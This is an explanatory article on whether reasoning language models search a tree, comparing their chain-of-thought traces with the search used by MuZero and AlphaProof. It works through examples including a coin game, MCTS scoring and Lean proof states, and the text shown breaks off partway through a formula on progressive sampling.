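# Do reasoning models search a tree? A comparison with MuZero and AlphaProof

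## What a search tree is, and where a reasoning model could hold one

A reasoning model is a large language model (a neural network that generates text) trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Each chain of thought, or trace, is the text between the question and the final answer. On a hard problem, a trace can run to thousands of words, and the model often starts on one approach, drops it, and comes back to try another.

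That looks much like what game-playing programs do when they search a tree of possible moves. Google DeepMind built two well-known examples: MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, and AlphaProof, which proves theorems in a formal language that a computer can check. In both, a search program repeatedly calls a neural network and keeps the tree in its own memory. One hypothesis is that reasoning models have learned to do something equivalent without such a program. People disagree about this partly because the evidence is mixed and partly because they mean different things by "search".

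### Searching a small game

Four coins lie on a table. Two players take turns, each removing one or two coins, and whoever takes the last coin wins. The first player can force a win on the third move, but only by starting with one coin.

A state is a complete description of the situation, in this case the number of coins left and whose turn it is. An action is a move. The present state is the root, and the search tree is the set of states that actions connect to it. Taking one coin leads to a state with three left, taking two leads to a state with two left, and each of these branches again. A node is a state's place in the tree. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) gives the textbook version, in which a successor function lists the states one step away and applying it repeatedly generates the tree layer by layer. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning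 Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tree's depth as the largest number of steps the searcher looks ahead and its breadth as the number of first moves the searcher considers.

To grow the tree, the searcher needs a transition model, which determines the state that follows an action. In the coin game, this is subtraction. In other settings it could be a rulebook, a proof checker or a trained network. Most searchers also have a policy, a function that gives each possible next action a probability. For example, a player's policy might give taking two coins a probability of 70%. A player can choose moves using only a policy, and a search program can use one to decide which branches to look at first.

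A value estimate predicts how well things will turn out from a given state. Suppose the first player uses a crude one that favors having fewer coins left. Leaving two coins scores −2 and leaving three scores −3, so the player takes two. This choice is myopic, meaning that it depends only on the states one step away. It loses because the opponent takes the remaining two coins.

Backup repairs the mistake. The searcher follows the branches further down and passes the values it finds there up the tree, so that they change the choice at the root. For two-player games the usual rule is minimax, which Chen and colleagues write in this form, with *h* for the value estimate and *s′* for the states one action below *s*:

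- V(s) = h(s) if the tree stops at s
- V(s) = the largest V(s′) if the searcher is to move at s
- V(s) = the smallest V(s′) if the opponent is to move at s

Score a win for the first player as +1 and a loss as −1. With two coins left the opponent can take both, so that state backs up −1. With three left the opponent can take one or two, and either way the first player clears the table, so that state backs up +1. The first player should take one coin. (MuZero averages where this rule takes maxima and minima, but the purpose is the same.)

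A player who has memorised the rule "always leave a multiple of three" also takes one coin, instantly and without searching. So a correct move does not show that the player searched a tree. The same problem arises with language models, where it is much harder to rule out memorised rules.

### Five marks of tree search

For the purpose of comparing reasoning models with MuZero and AlphaProof, a process counts as tree search if it has five marks:

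1. It represents alternatives, at least two different actions from the same state.
2. It predicts their consequences, that is, the states that would follow and not just the names of the moves.
3. It evaluates those states.
4. It returns to earlier nodes and continues from there, where a single line of reasoning would only run forward.
5. It lets the evaluations decide the choice, those of deeper nodes included. Had a value further down come out differently, the action at the root could have changed.

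Descriptions of search programs rarely list the last of these. Sharon, for example, divides a search over written reasoning steps into a proposal mechanism, an evaluation mechanism, a goal test and a search strategy. Those four parts are enough for an ordinary program, because anyone can read the line of code that picks the action with the best backed-up value. A language model has no such line, and it may write down a careful comparison and then choose on other grounds. The clause about deeper nodes is also needed, because without it the impatient coin player, who compared two states by a crude estimate, would count as searching a very small tree.

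Prediction can also fail without anyone noticing. A model can name a legal move and then describe a board that the move would not produce.

### How a reasoning model produces its text

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, given the question and everything written so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. The model then repeats this step with the new token added to the text. This loop produces both the chain of thought and the answer.

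To produce each token, a model passes the text through a fixed stack of layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a current model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI, with 40 layers and room for up to one million tokens of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two of the laboratory's earlier models, which have 43 and 61 layers. The number of layers does not increase for harder problems. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous one, all the steps have to fit into those layers unless the model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back.

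The model reads back what it has written through attention, the mechanism by which a layer draws on information from earlier tokens. A branch written several pages ago therefore remains available, though not always in full detail. In the smaller of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4*, attention covers the latest 128 tokens directly and reaches the rest through compressed entries. In one type of layer, each entry stands for four tokens, and the layer selects 512 entries at a time. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) offers the intuition that language models may struggle to update an internal state reliably over long stretches but can update the text in front of them, which then works as an external memory. If that is right, long searches would tend to be written out, though short ones could still fit inside the layers.

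Search terms such as "action" and "policy" can apply to a language model at two levels, which causes some confusion. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) treats each token as an action and the next-token probabilities as the policy. In that sense, every language model has a policy. The hypothesis about trees is that the model compares larger units, such as moves in a game or steps in a proof.

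### How it learns to reason

Developers start from a model that has already learned to predict text, and usually fine-tune it on worked examples. They then train it by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the dominant approach for reasoning models. The model makes several attempts at each question, a checker scores the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, whose developers skipped the worked examples and rewarded correct final answers in a fixed format, without constraining the reasoning itself. During training, its average score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6%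 to 77.9%. The paper also reports that its responses grew longer and included more checking of earlier steps and more exploration of alternatives.

According to the supplement to their paper, the method takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average of its group and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in five is correct (reward 1 for that attempt, 0 for the others), the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct attempt gets +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. That number applies to the whole attempt, including any dead ends. The method doesn't score branches separately, so a model can get the full reward by searching, recalling a rule or guessing correctly.

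The team also did not use a separate value network. Such a network would have to predict the final reward from an unfinished trace, which they considered especially hard when the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. So if R1 evaluates states at all, it uses the same network that writes the text.

Some of the 15,000 logic questions in the training set are instances of the game of 24, in which the player must combine given numbers to make 24 and the obvious method is to try out combinations. The 26,000 mathematics questions leave out proofs because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. (AlphaProof uses a proof checker for this.) Unlike R1-Zero, the released R1 learned first from examples that the developers had shaped to include reflection and verification. They write in the supplement that its vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered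 heuristics". A phrase like "wait, let me try something else" in an R1 trace may therefore come from the style of those examples as much as from search.

### Three places where a tree could sit

In *external search*, the arrangement used in MuZero and AlphaProof, a separate program holds the tree and calls the network many times. Researchers have also built external search around language models. In Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, the program prompts the model to propose several next steps and rate each one, then decides which to pursue. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with the game of 24 on the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. At each level the model proposes three steps and rates them "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program prunes the bad ones, until a branch reaches a solution such as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Sharon describes the language model in this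 role as a stateless component. Anyone with access to the program can print the tree and read the rule that picks the winner in the code, but this doesn't show how good the predictions and ratings are.

In *written search*, the model is called once, and the tree, if there is one, is written out in a single chain of thought. For the coins, it might read "Taking two leaves two, and then the opponent takes both and wins. Back to the start, taking one leaves three." The model deletes nothing, so it returns to a node by mentioning it again. An observer has to reconstruct the tree from the text. *TsuGO* (2026) does this for Go problems about whether a group of stones can survive. It turns each trace into a sequence of proposed moves and verdicts (win, lose or undetermined), and counts a jump to an already visited candidate as backtracking. Chen and colleagues used a second language model, GPT-5,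 to extract every move explicitly considered in a trace about a game of four-in-a-row, and checked the results against trees extracted by hand.

This kind of study requires the full text of a model's reasoning, but the makers of proprietary models release only summaries. Chen and colleagues ran a tournament among 27 models and could analyse the traces of 14. Most of what we know about written search therefore comes from models with open weights.

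*Internal search* would take place in the network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to a token. The text might then show only a single confident line of reasoning, or only an answer. To find a tree, an observer would have to read the activations, for instance with a probe (a small classifier trained to extract a quantity from them), and then alter them to see whether the answer changes. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied a model that deliberates without writing anything, and decoded its leading answer at every step on multiple-choice questions. Probability first spread over the candidates and then settled on a favourite, which the model abandoned in 32% of cases, mostly for the better. This is suggestive, but the model has a special design, and the candidates were answers printed in the question. Shifting probability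 among four given options doesn't require predicting what follows from an action, so the second mark is missing.

The three places can overlap. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out that when a search appears as one sequence of text, the model can put each component into words or leave it implicit, and that it must carry out the implicit ones internally to continue the sequence accurately. For example, a trace might list two moves and a verdict on each, while the model evaluates the moves in its activations. The common division of reasoning models into "explicit" and "implicit" hides this overlap. In *Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Barth and colleagues (2025) call a model "explicit" if it has a search mechanism outside the weights and "implicit" if its reasoning structure is in the weights, so "implicit" covers both written and internal search.

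### Two hypotheses under one name

The claim that reasoning models search a tree has a weak form and a strong form.

The weak form of the claim is that traces contain branches, meaning that the model lists two or more alternatives at the same point and follows at least one of them further. The strong form is that all five marks are present when the model works out its answer, whether in the text, in the activations or in a mixture of the two.

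The weak form is fairly easy to establish, at least for open models on suitable problems, by reading the traces and finding the branches, as both Guo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did. The strong form requires much more, and evidence for the weak form is not enough to establish it. For example, Chen and colleagues found models playing four-in-a-row that wrote out lines several moves deep but then chose almost entirely by the states one move away, so they met only the weak form.

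Much of the argument confuses whether a model searches with how well it searches. An enthusiast who quotes a trace full of second thoughts hasn't shown that the model plans as MuZero does. Sceptics point to failures on long planning problems as proof that the branches in a trace play no real part in the reasoning, but a model can search badly, and a failed plan is little evidence of how the model arrived at it. Chen and colleagues similarly complain that both camps in the wider debate over planning have argued mainly from results, without examining the structure of the reasoning that led to them.

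The strong form does not imply the weak one, despite their names. A model that searched entirely in its activations and wrote down only the winning line would satisfy the strong form but not the weak one. Someone who saw only its traces could not tell it apart from the coin player who knows about multiples of three.

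## How MuZero searches with a model it has learned

MuZero's search is unusual because its transition model is learned. AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for Go, chess and shogi, searched with a simulator that applied the rules and returned the exact position after each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which searches without this simulator. MuZero learns from its own games to predict what its actions lead to, and it uses those predictions to search.

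This makes MuZero a better comparison for reasoning models than an ordinary chess program. A language model working on a Go position has no simulator either, so if it looks ahead, it has to predict the positions itself, and any errors can accumulate from one step to the next.

### The three networks

MuZero uses three functions, all of them neural networks:

- The representation function *h* turns what the program has observed into a hidden state, a block of numbers that becomes the root of the tree: s₀ = h(observations). In chess the input is the last 100 board positions, and in Atari it is the last 32 screens with the actions that led to them.
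- The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and a candidate action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state: rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ). This is the transition model.
- The prediction function *f* takes a hidden state and gives a policy and a value estimate: pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ).

The program applies *h* once per search. To look three moves ahead, it then applies *g* three times, feeding each output back in as the next input. It never uses a real board below the root. In the coin game from the previous section, *h* would encode "four coins, first player to move", and *g* would have to learn from experience what taking a coin does, because it isn't programmed to subtract.

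AlphaZero also used the rules to rule out illegal moves throughout the tree and to stop the search where a game ends. MuZero checks legality only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the policy, which quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. Its search can continue past the end of a game, so the developers trained the network to keep predicting the same result after that point.

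### One simulation, step by step

MuZero uses a version of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows the tree one simulation at a time. For each move from each node, it stores the visit count, the mean value found so far, the policy's probability for the move (its prior), the predicted reward and the predicted next state.

A simulation begins with selection. Starting at the root, the program gives each available move a score, follows the move with the highest score, and repeats this at the next node until it reaches a move it has not tried from that node. The appendix by Schrittwieser and colleagues gives the score as:

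score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)) × [c₁ + log((N + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

Here Q(a) is the mean value of move *a*, P(a) its prior, n(a) the number of visits to it, and N the number of visits to all moves from the same node. The constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652. Because c₂ is large, the bracketed term stays close to 1.25 in small searches and reaches only about 1.29 after 800 visits.

The formula adds a bonus to each move's value, Q. The bonus is larger for moves that the policy favors, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. Values in Atari can reach hundreds of thousands of points, which would make the bonus negligible, so the program first rescales Q to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far.

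Suppose a node has two moves, A and B, and the search has passed through them ten times.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

For A the bonus is 0.7 × √10 / 9 × 1.25, and for B it is 0.3 × √10 / 3 × 1.25. The policy gives A more than twice the probability it gives B, but B has the higher value and has been visited only twice, so the program tries B next.

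Expansion follows. The program applies *g* once to predict the state after the untried move, applies *f* once to get a policy and a value for it, and adds the new node to the tree with all its visit counts at zero. A simulation therefore costs at most one call to each of these networks, however long the path that led to the new node. (Older versions of MCTS would play the game out at random from there to see who won. MuZero takes the value estimate instead.)

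In the next step, called backup, the program goes back up the path and updates the mean value and visit count of every move on it. In board games, where the only reward is the final result, the program includes the new value in each average. In Atari, the player scores points during the game, so the program adds the predicted rewards below each node to the value of the new node, discounting by a factor of 0.997 per step. If a two-step path has predicted rewards of 0 and 10 and ends in a state worth 50, the amount that reaches the root is 0 + 0.997 × 10 + 0.997² × 50, or about 59.7.

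In the example, suppose the new node below B gets a low value of 0.10. The mean value of B falls to (0.55 + 0.55 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.40. B's score is now 0.71, while A's has risen to 0.72 because the total number of visits has grown, so the next simulation goes to A. If the new node had also received 0.55, the next simulation would have gone to B again.

### From visit counts to a move

When the simulations are over, the program chooses a move by its visits at the root:

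probability of a = n(a)^(1/T) / Σ n(b)^(1/T)

T is a temperature that controls how strongly the choice favors the most visited move. With eight visits to A and two to B, T = 1 gives A a probability of 80%, T = 0.5 gives 94%, and T = 0.25 gives 99.6%. In the Atari experiments, the developers lowered T through these three values during training to make play less exploratory.

After ten simulations, A is the favorite even though B has the higher value, because the prior dominates a short search. B's value rests on only two visits at that point. If both values hold up, the formula splits the visits about evenly with 50 simulations and gives B roughly four fifths of them with 800, as the values come to outweigh the prior.

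The search also returns a value for the root, which is the average over all its visits. In the ten-visit example that is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.43, whereas the minimax rule would give 0.55. The difference shrinks as the search concentrates on the better moves. With accurate values, this kind of search converges on the best policy in one-player problems and on the minimax value in two-player games.

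The five marks of tree search are built into MuZero's algorithm. Each node holds alternative moves, *g* predicts their consequences, and *f* evaluates them. Every simulation starts again from the root and can branch off at any node, and the values found deeper in the tree determine which branches get the most visits.

### What the networks learn from

MuZero produces its own training data by playing with search and storing the games. To train on a stored position, the program encodes it with *h* and then applies *g* for K = 5 steps along the moves that were actually played. At each step it compares the predictions with the record. Schrittwieser and colleagues write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as:

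loss = Σ (from k = 0 to K) [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₖ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The three terms in the bracket measure errors in reward, value and policy, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The reward target *u* is the reward the program received at that point in the game. Board games have no rewards before the end, so the developers drop the reward term for them. The value target *z* is the final result in board games. Atari games can last for half an hour, so their *z* is the discounted reward over the next ten steps plus the value the search assigned to the position reached after them.

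The policy target π is the set of move probabilities that the search produced from its visit counts. If the policy gave A a probability of 0.7 and the search ended with 80% of its visits on A, training pushes the policy from 0.7 towards 0.8. A better policy then guides the next search, which yields better targets. MuZero gets a full set of target probabilities for every position it searched, which is a much richer training signal than the single number DeepSeek-R1 gets per attempt.

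A variant called MuZero Reanalyze reruns the search on old games with the newest network and uses the new results as training targets. Limited to 200 million frames of play per Atari game, it reached a median score of 731%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. The best earlier method had reached 431% with the same amount of play.

### Hidden states that do not describe the board

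No term in the loss compares a hidden state with the real position, so the network can represent a position in any way that lets it predict the right rewards, values and policies up to five steps ahead.

The coin game shows how much such a representation can leave out. A player wins by leaving a multiple of three coins, so a model could keep only the remainder after dividing the number of coins by three, and update it with each move. The model would represent three coins and six coins identically and could not detect the end of the game, yet a search inside it would find the right move from any starting number.

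Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Take a policy π and a function *v* that gives each state a number. The Bellman update of *v* at a state is the reward to expect from the next action, plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

Tπ[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

The action A comes from the policy and the next state S′ from the model. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. The larger the sets, the fewer models qualify. If the sets include all policies and all functions, only a perfect model of the environment qualifies.

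*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, qualifies that last result, which suggests that ignoring detail must eventually do harm. It requires only that a model give the correct long-run value for each policy. Many different models meet this requirement even when the set contains every policy, and the best policy in any of them is also the best policy in the real environment. These models can ignore anything that never affects the value, such as the background of an image. Grimm and colleagues also argue that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error of such a model, so reducing the loss pushes the network towards correct long-run values.

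A learned model can be reliable for the policies it was trained on and unreliable for others. The remainder model is right about the coin game as long as both players play perfectly. If both move at random, the player to move wins about 25% of the time with three coins left and about 41% with six. The remainder model represents these two positions identically, so it must get at least one of the probabilities wrong.

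This loosens the second mark of search, the prediction of consequences, for reasoning models. A predicted state doesn't have to be a readable picture of the situation, as long as it contains the information the evaluation needs. A language model may therefore be looking ahead even if researchers find no board in its activations.

### DeepMind's own tests of the search

Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, in both training and evaluation. Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its median human-normalized score over 57 Atari games was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program, which does not search.

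They then tested the finished Go network with different amounts of search, up to ten seconds per move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training. At the same speed, ten seconds allows about 80,000 simulations instead of 800. Play improved over the whole range and kept up with AlphaZero, which searched with a perfect simulator. In Go, at least, a transition model trained on five-step sequences could support searches far larger than those used in training.

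In Atari, by contrast, scores rose only slightly with more simulations, flattened at around 100 and then dipped a little. The team put this down to a less accurate model. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network without any search. Their explanation is that by the end of training the policy had absorbed the benefits of the searches it learned from. Like the coin player who has memorised "leave a multiple of three", the network can play well without searching a tree.

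Two experiments on Ms. Pacman tested how search during training affects learning. In one, MuZero ran only six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, and still learned an effective policy. Networks trained with more simulations improved faster and scored much higher by the end. In the other, the developers kept the network size but replaced the training objective with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action without search. This version matched R2D2's final score but learned more slowly than MuZero and scored far lower.

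### How far ahead the predictions hold

The Go result suggests that the model is accurate, but it only measures who wins. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues added a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen, to see what the hidden states contain. They trained small versions of MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, again with five-step sequences.

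In the two board games, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few steps and were blurred by step 20. The errors were larger in the Atari games, especially for small moving objects. Ghosts and balls faded, and in Breakout the decoder could not show the ball even before any prediction. Because the decoder was part of the training, the hidden states may carry more of the picture than they otherwise would. Playing strength changed little, however, and Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, had also found that training MuZero to reconstruct its observations left its behavior much the same.

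Guei and colleagues also showed a Gomoku search tree with its decoded boards. Some nodes were impossible positions, including one with a stone placed on an occupied point. Others came after the game had ended. In one line, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the value estimate correctly did not change. Across 500 games, value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game.

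Averaging seems to be part of the reason MuZero plays well despite inaccurate predictions. In Go, Guei and colleagues found that the mean of 15 or 30 value predictions along a line had a much smaller error than a single prediction, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancel. They also argue that MCTS still settles on the best action if the errors average out to zero as visits accumulate. That condition failed in their Pong data, where the predictions were consistently biased in one direction. Averaging made no difference there, though the errors stayed within bounds.

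With more simulations, performance improved in Go and Gomoku and stayed near-perfect in Pong, but it got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman once the search ran to thousands of simulations.

The policy is the other part of the answer. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 20 to 30 agents in each of three environments: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total reward that the learned model predicted with the total that the environment would actually give.

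The error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily up to the five or ten steps used in training. This held even for the agent's own policy, which had generated the models' training data, so the models were not fully value equivalent even for that policy. The team then tried every possible sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole) and found larger errors for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training were also inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agent developed later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits what search can discover, because searching deeper does not help if the model wrongly predicts that a good plan is bad.

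To test the consequences, He and colleagues removed the policy's guidance, so that the search treated all moves as equally promising. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the learned model to isolate the model's contribution. This search worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true environment, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Search guided by the policy did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout.

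They conclude that the prior helps MuZero's search in two ways. It saves time by pointing to good moves, as it did in AlphaZero, and it keeps the search among sequences that the model can predict. They confirmed the second effect directly in Cart Pole, where value errors were smaller on the paths the search explored with the prior's guidance than on those it explored without it. These are small problems, and nobody would use MuZero without its value network, so we can infer little about Go from the failures. But they do show that a learned model can be useless for an open-ended search even when it is good enough for a guided one.

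### What the search contributes

If the model is this fragile, search may matter less when choosing a move than it appears to. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by switching off the uses of search one at a time. Search can supply the learning targets and choose the moves that generate data during training, and it can choose the moves in the test after training. They ran five versions on eight tasks, including two Atari games, 9×9 Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and scored them on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

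| Version | Learning targets | Moves in training | Moves in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | one step ahead | policy alone | policy alone | 46.7% |
| Learn | full search | policy alone | policy alone | 68.5% |
| Data | one step ahead | full search | policy alone | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | full search | full search | policy alone | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | full search | full search | full search | 100% |

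Most of the benefit came from search during training. An agent that trained with full search but played without any still scored 90.3%. Search at test time helped strongly in only two tasks, 9×9 Go and Acrobot, which requires swinging up a double pendulum. This agrees with DeepMind's earlier finding that extra search helps in Go but makes little difference in Atari.

The trees didn't have to be deep, either. When the team limited the search in training to two steps, the resulting policy was still reasonably strong, even in Go and Sokoban, although deeper trees did help in those two games. A two-step tree is enough for the fifth mark, because values beyond the first step can change the choice. So a reasoning model would differ from MuZero if its choice were myopic, but not just because the search in its trace was shallow.

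Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MCTS in the trained agents with breadth-first search, which ignores the prior, expands every move at one depth before going deeper, and backs up the highest value it finds. Performance collapsed, and in Sokoban the agent did much worse than the policy network alone, even when the team replaced the learned transition model with the real simulator. The fault therefore lay in the value estimates. The team suggests that these are least reliable for moves the policy would rarely make, all of which breadth-first search examines. Taking the maximum probably makes the problem worse because it selects the most overrated state, whereas an average would dilute that state's effect.

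A final experiment tested whether search helps in unfamiliar situations, which is often the reason people give for using it. The team trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pacman and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, performance improved slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the real simulator, the gains were larger, but performance still levelled off far below that of an agent trained on the new mazes, and had started to fall by the time the search reached 3,125 simulations. AlphaProof gets exact transitions from its proof checker, which removes one source of error, but its search still depends on how well the policy and value estimates generalize to new problems.

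## How AlphaProof searches for a proof

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Lean computes the result of each move, so AlphaProof does not have to predict it. Google DeepMind announced the system in July 2024, and Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the method in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). They adapted the search from AlphaZero and a variant of MuZero, and changed it in several places because a proof differs from a game.

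### States and moves in a proof

Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). A user states a theorem and proves it with tactics, short commands that each change what remains to be proved. The proof state consists of the hypotheses (the facts available so far) and the goals (the statements still to prove). When no goals remain, a small program called the kernel checks the whole proof.

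In a minimal example from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, the hypothesis is a = b and the goal is b = a. One tactic, which turns the hypothesis around, closes the goal. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, give a longer one. Their system, built mainly at Meta, is AlphaProof's closest predecessor. The theorem says that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k for any natural number k, and the proof takes four tactics:

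1. Induction on k replaces the goal with two subgoals. The first is n + 0 ≤ m + 0. The second is n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1, with n + k ≤ m + k as a new hypothesis.
2. The first subgoal is the original hypothesis, so a tactic that cites it closes that branch.
3. In the second, a library theorem removes the 1 from both sides and leaves n + k ≤ m + k.
4. This is the new hypothesis, and citing it completes the proof.

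In AlphaProof's search, each state is a proof state and each action is a tactic. The network takes the state as text and outputs a tactic as text. Each tactic brings a reward of −1, so the value of a state is minus the number of tactics still needed, and the search favors short proofs.

### Why the transitions are exact

When AlphaProof tries a tactic, Lean runs it and returns either an error or the next proof state. The program can save any state and resume from it, unchanged, thousands of simulations later. The fiftieth state in a Lean proof is as reliable as the first, which is not true of MuZero's predictions. An illegal step produces an error instead of a node, so AlphaProof's tree has none of the impossible positions found in MuZero's.

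This accuracy depends on some engineering. Lean is slow compared with a neural network, so the DeepMind team compiled common tactics to faster code and limited how long each tactic could run. A legal tactic can therefore fail only because it takes too long. The interface between Lean and the search program can also be faulty. Kripner and Straka (2026) report that the one they used for *NanoProof*, an open reimplementation of AlphaProof's method on a small budget, had accepted some invalid proofs. Both teams rerun every finished proof separately in Lean.

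An exact transition model also isn't enough to determine which states are worth reaching. A second-rate chess move often leaves the outcome undecided, but in theorem proving, as Lample and colleagues point out, a legal tactic frequently leaves a goal that can no longer be proved, and the search may waste much of its budget there. Other legal tactics lead back to a goal already on the path from the root, as 18% of the otherwise valid tactics did in one NanoProof run.

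### One simulation

AlphaProof's proof network is a transformer with 3 billion parameters, the same kind of network used in language models. Given a proof state, it produces a value estimate and a policy, from which the program samples six tactics at a time. The network corresponds to MuZero's prediction function *f*, and Lean corresponds to the dynamics function *g*.

As in MuZero, a simulation starts at the root and follows the action with the highest score at each node. With the constants that Hubert and colleagues list in their supplement, the score is:

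score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a)^(1/200) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) = 0.99^(−V(a) − 1)

c = 0.001 + log((N + 3,201) / 3,200)

P, N and n have the same meanings as in MuZero's formula. V(a) is minus the current estimate of the number of steps needed to finish the proof, including *a*. A tactic that finishes the proof has V = −1 and therefore Q = 1, and each additional step needed multiplies Q by 0.99.

The constants make this search behave differently from MuZero's. The exponent 1/200 almost removes the differences between the policy's probabilities, since a tactic with a probability of 50% gets a weight of 0.997 and one with 1% gets 0.977. The policy mainly affects the search earlier, by determining which six tactics enter the tree. The factor c starts near zero and reaches about 0.27 after 1,000 visits, whereas MuZero's equivalent starts at 1.25. AlphaProof therefore follows its value estimates closely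 at first and explores more widely later.

The search also assumes that every untried tactic is 32 steps worse than the parent node's estimate. If the parent is worth −6, an untried tactic is valued at −38, which gives it a Q of 0.69, while a tried tactic worth −6 has a Q of 0.95. So the search tends to pursue the first promising line, and the exploration bonus takes on the order of a hundred visits to make up the difference.

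The program expands the new node at the end of the path. It samples six tactics, Lean runs them, and the program discards the invalid ones. If two tactics lead to the same state, it keeps the one that is shorter and quicker to run. Evaluation and backup then work much as in MuZero.

### When a tactic splits the goal

Induction in the example above produced two subgoals. At most nodes in the tree, one successful tactic is enough, but after a split like this, every subgoal has to be proved. AlphaProof represents the split with an AND node, whose children are the subgoals, and gives the node the value of its hardest child.

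Suppose the search is comparing two tactics, each of which costs 1:

| Tactic | Subgoals it leaves | Value of the hardest | Value of the tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 and −7 | −7 | −8 |
| B | −5 | −5 | −6 |

B is better. A's easy subgoal makes no difference to the comparison, and it would make none if it were worth −1 or −6.

Hubert and colleagues chose the minimum of the subgoals' values because it encourages the program to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. Adding the values instead would count every tactic in the proof. A would then be worth −10 and still rank below B, but the two rules disagree about a third tactic, C, which leaves two subgoals worth −4 each. C is worth −5 by AlphaProof's rule, which ranks it above B, and −9 by the sum, which ranks it below B. In the induction proof, the longest branch has three tactics (induction, removing the 1, citing the hypothesis),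 so the theorem is worth −3 although the proof contains four tactics.

A simulation that reaches an AND node continues into only one of the subgoals. At these nodes the program replaces Q with 1 − Q in the formula, which favors the hardest subgoal not yet proved. This makes sense because progress on an easy subgoal is useless if the hard one is impossible to prove. The preference is mild, though, because the formula also multiplies the exploration bonus by 64 at these nodes. With subgoals worth −2 and −7, only about 56 of the first 100 visits would go to the harder one if the estimates stayed the same.

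HyperTree Proof Search instead followed all the subgoals at once in each simulation. The simulation ended with a partial proof, and the program then expanded the proof's open leaves together. A goal's value was the probability that it could be proved. The program multiplied the subgoals' values to get their parent's, so subgoals at 0.9 and 0.5 gave their parent 0.45. For simplicity, the team assumed that success on one subgoal was independent of success on the others.

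### Adding tactics and keeping the tree

A Go player never has more than 362 options, but the number of possible tactics is unlimited. If the six that the program sampled at a node are all bad, no amount of searching below them will help. AlphaProof therefore uses progressive sampling, which adds six more tactics to a node that the search visits often. It does this whenever

n ≤ 0.01 × N^0.6

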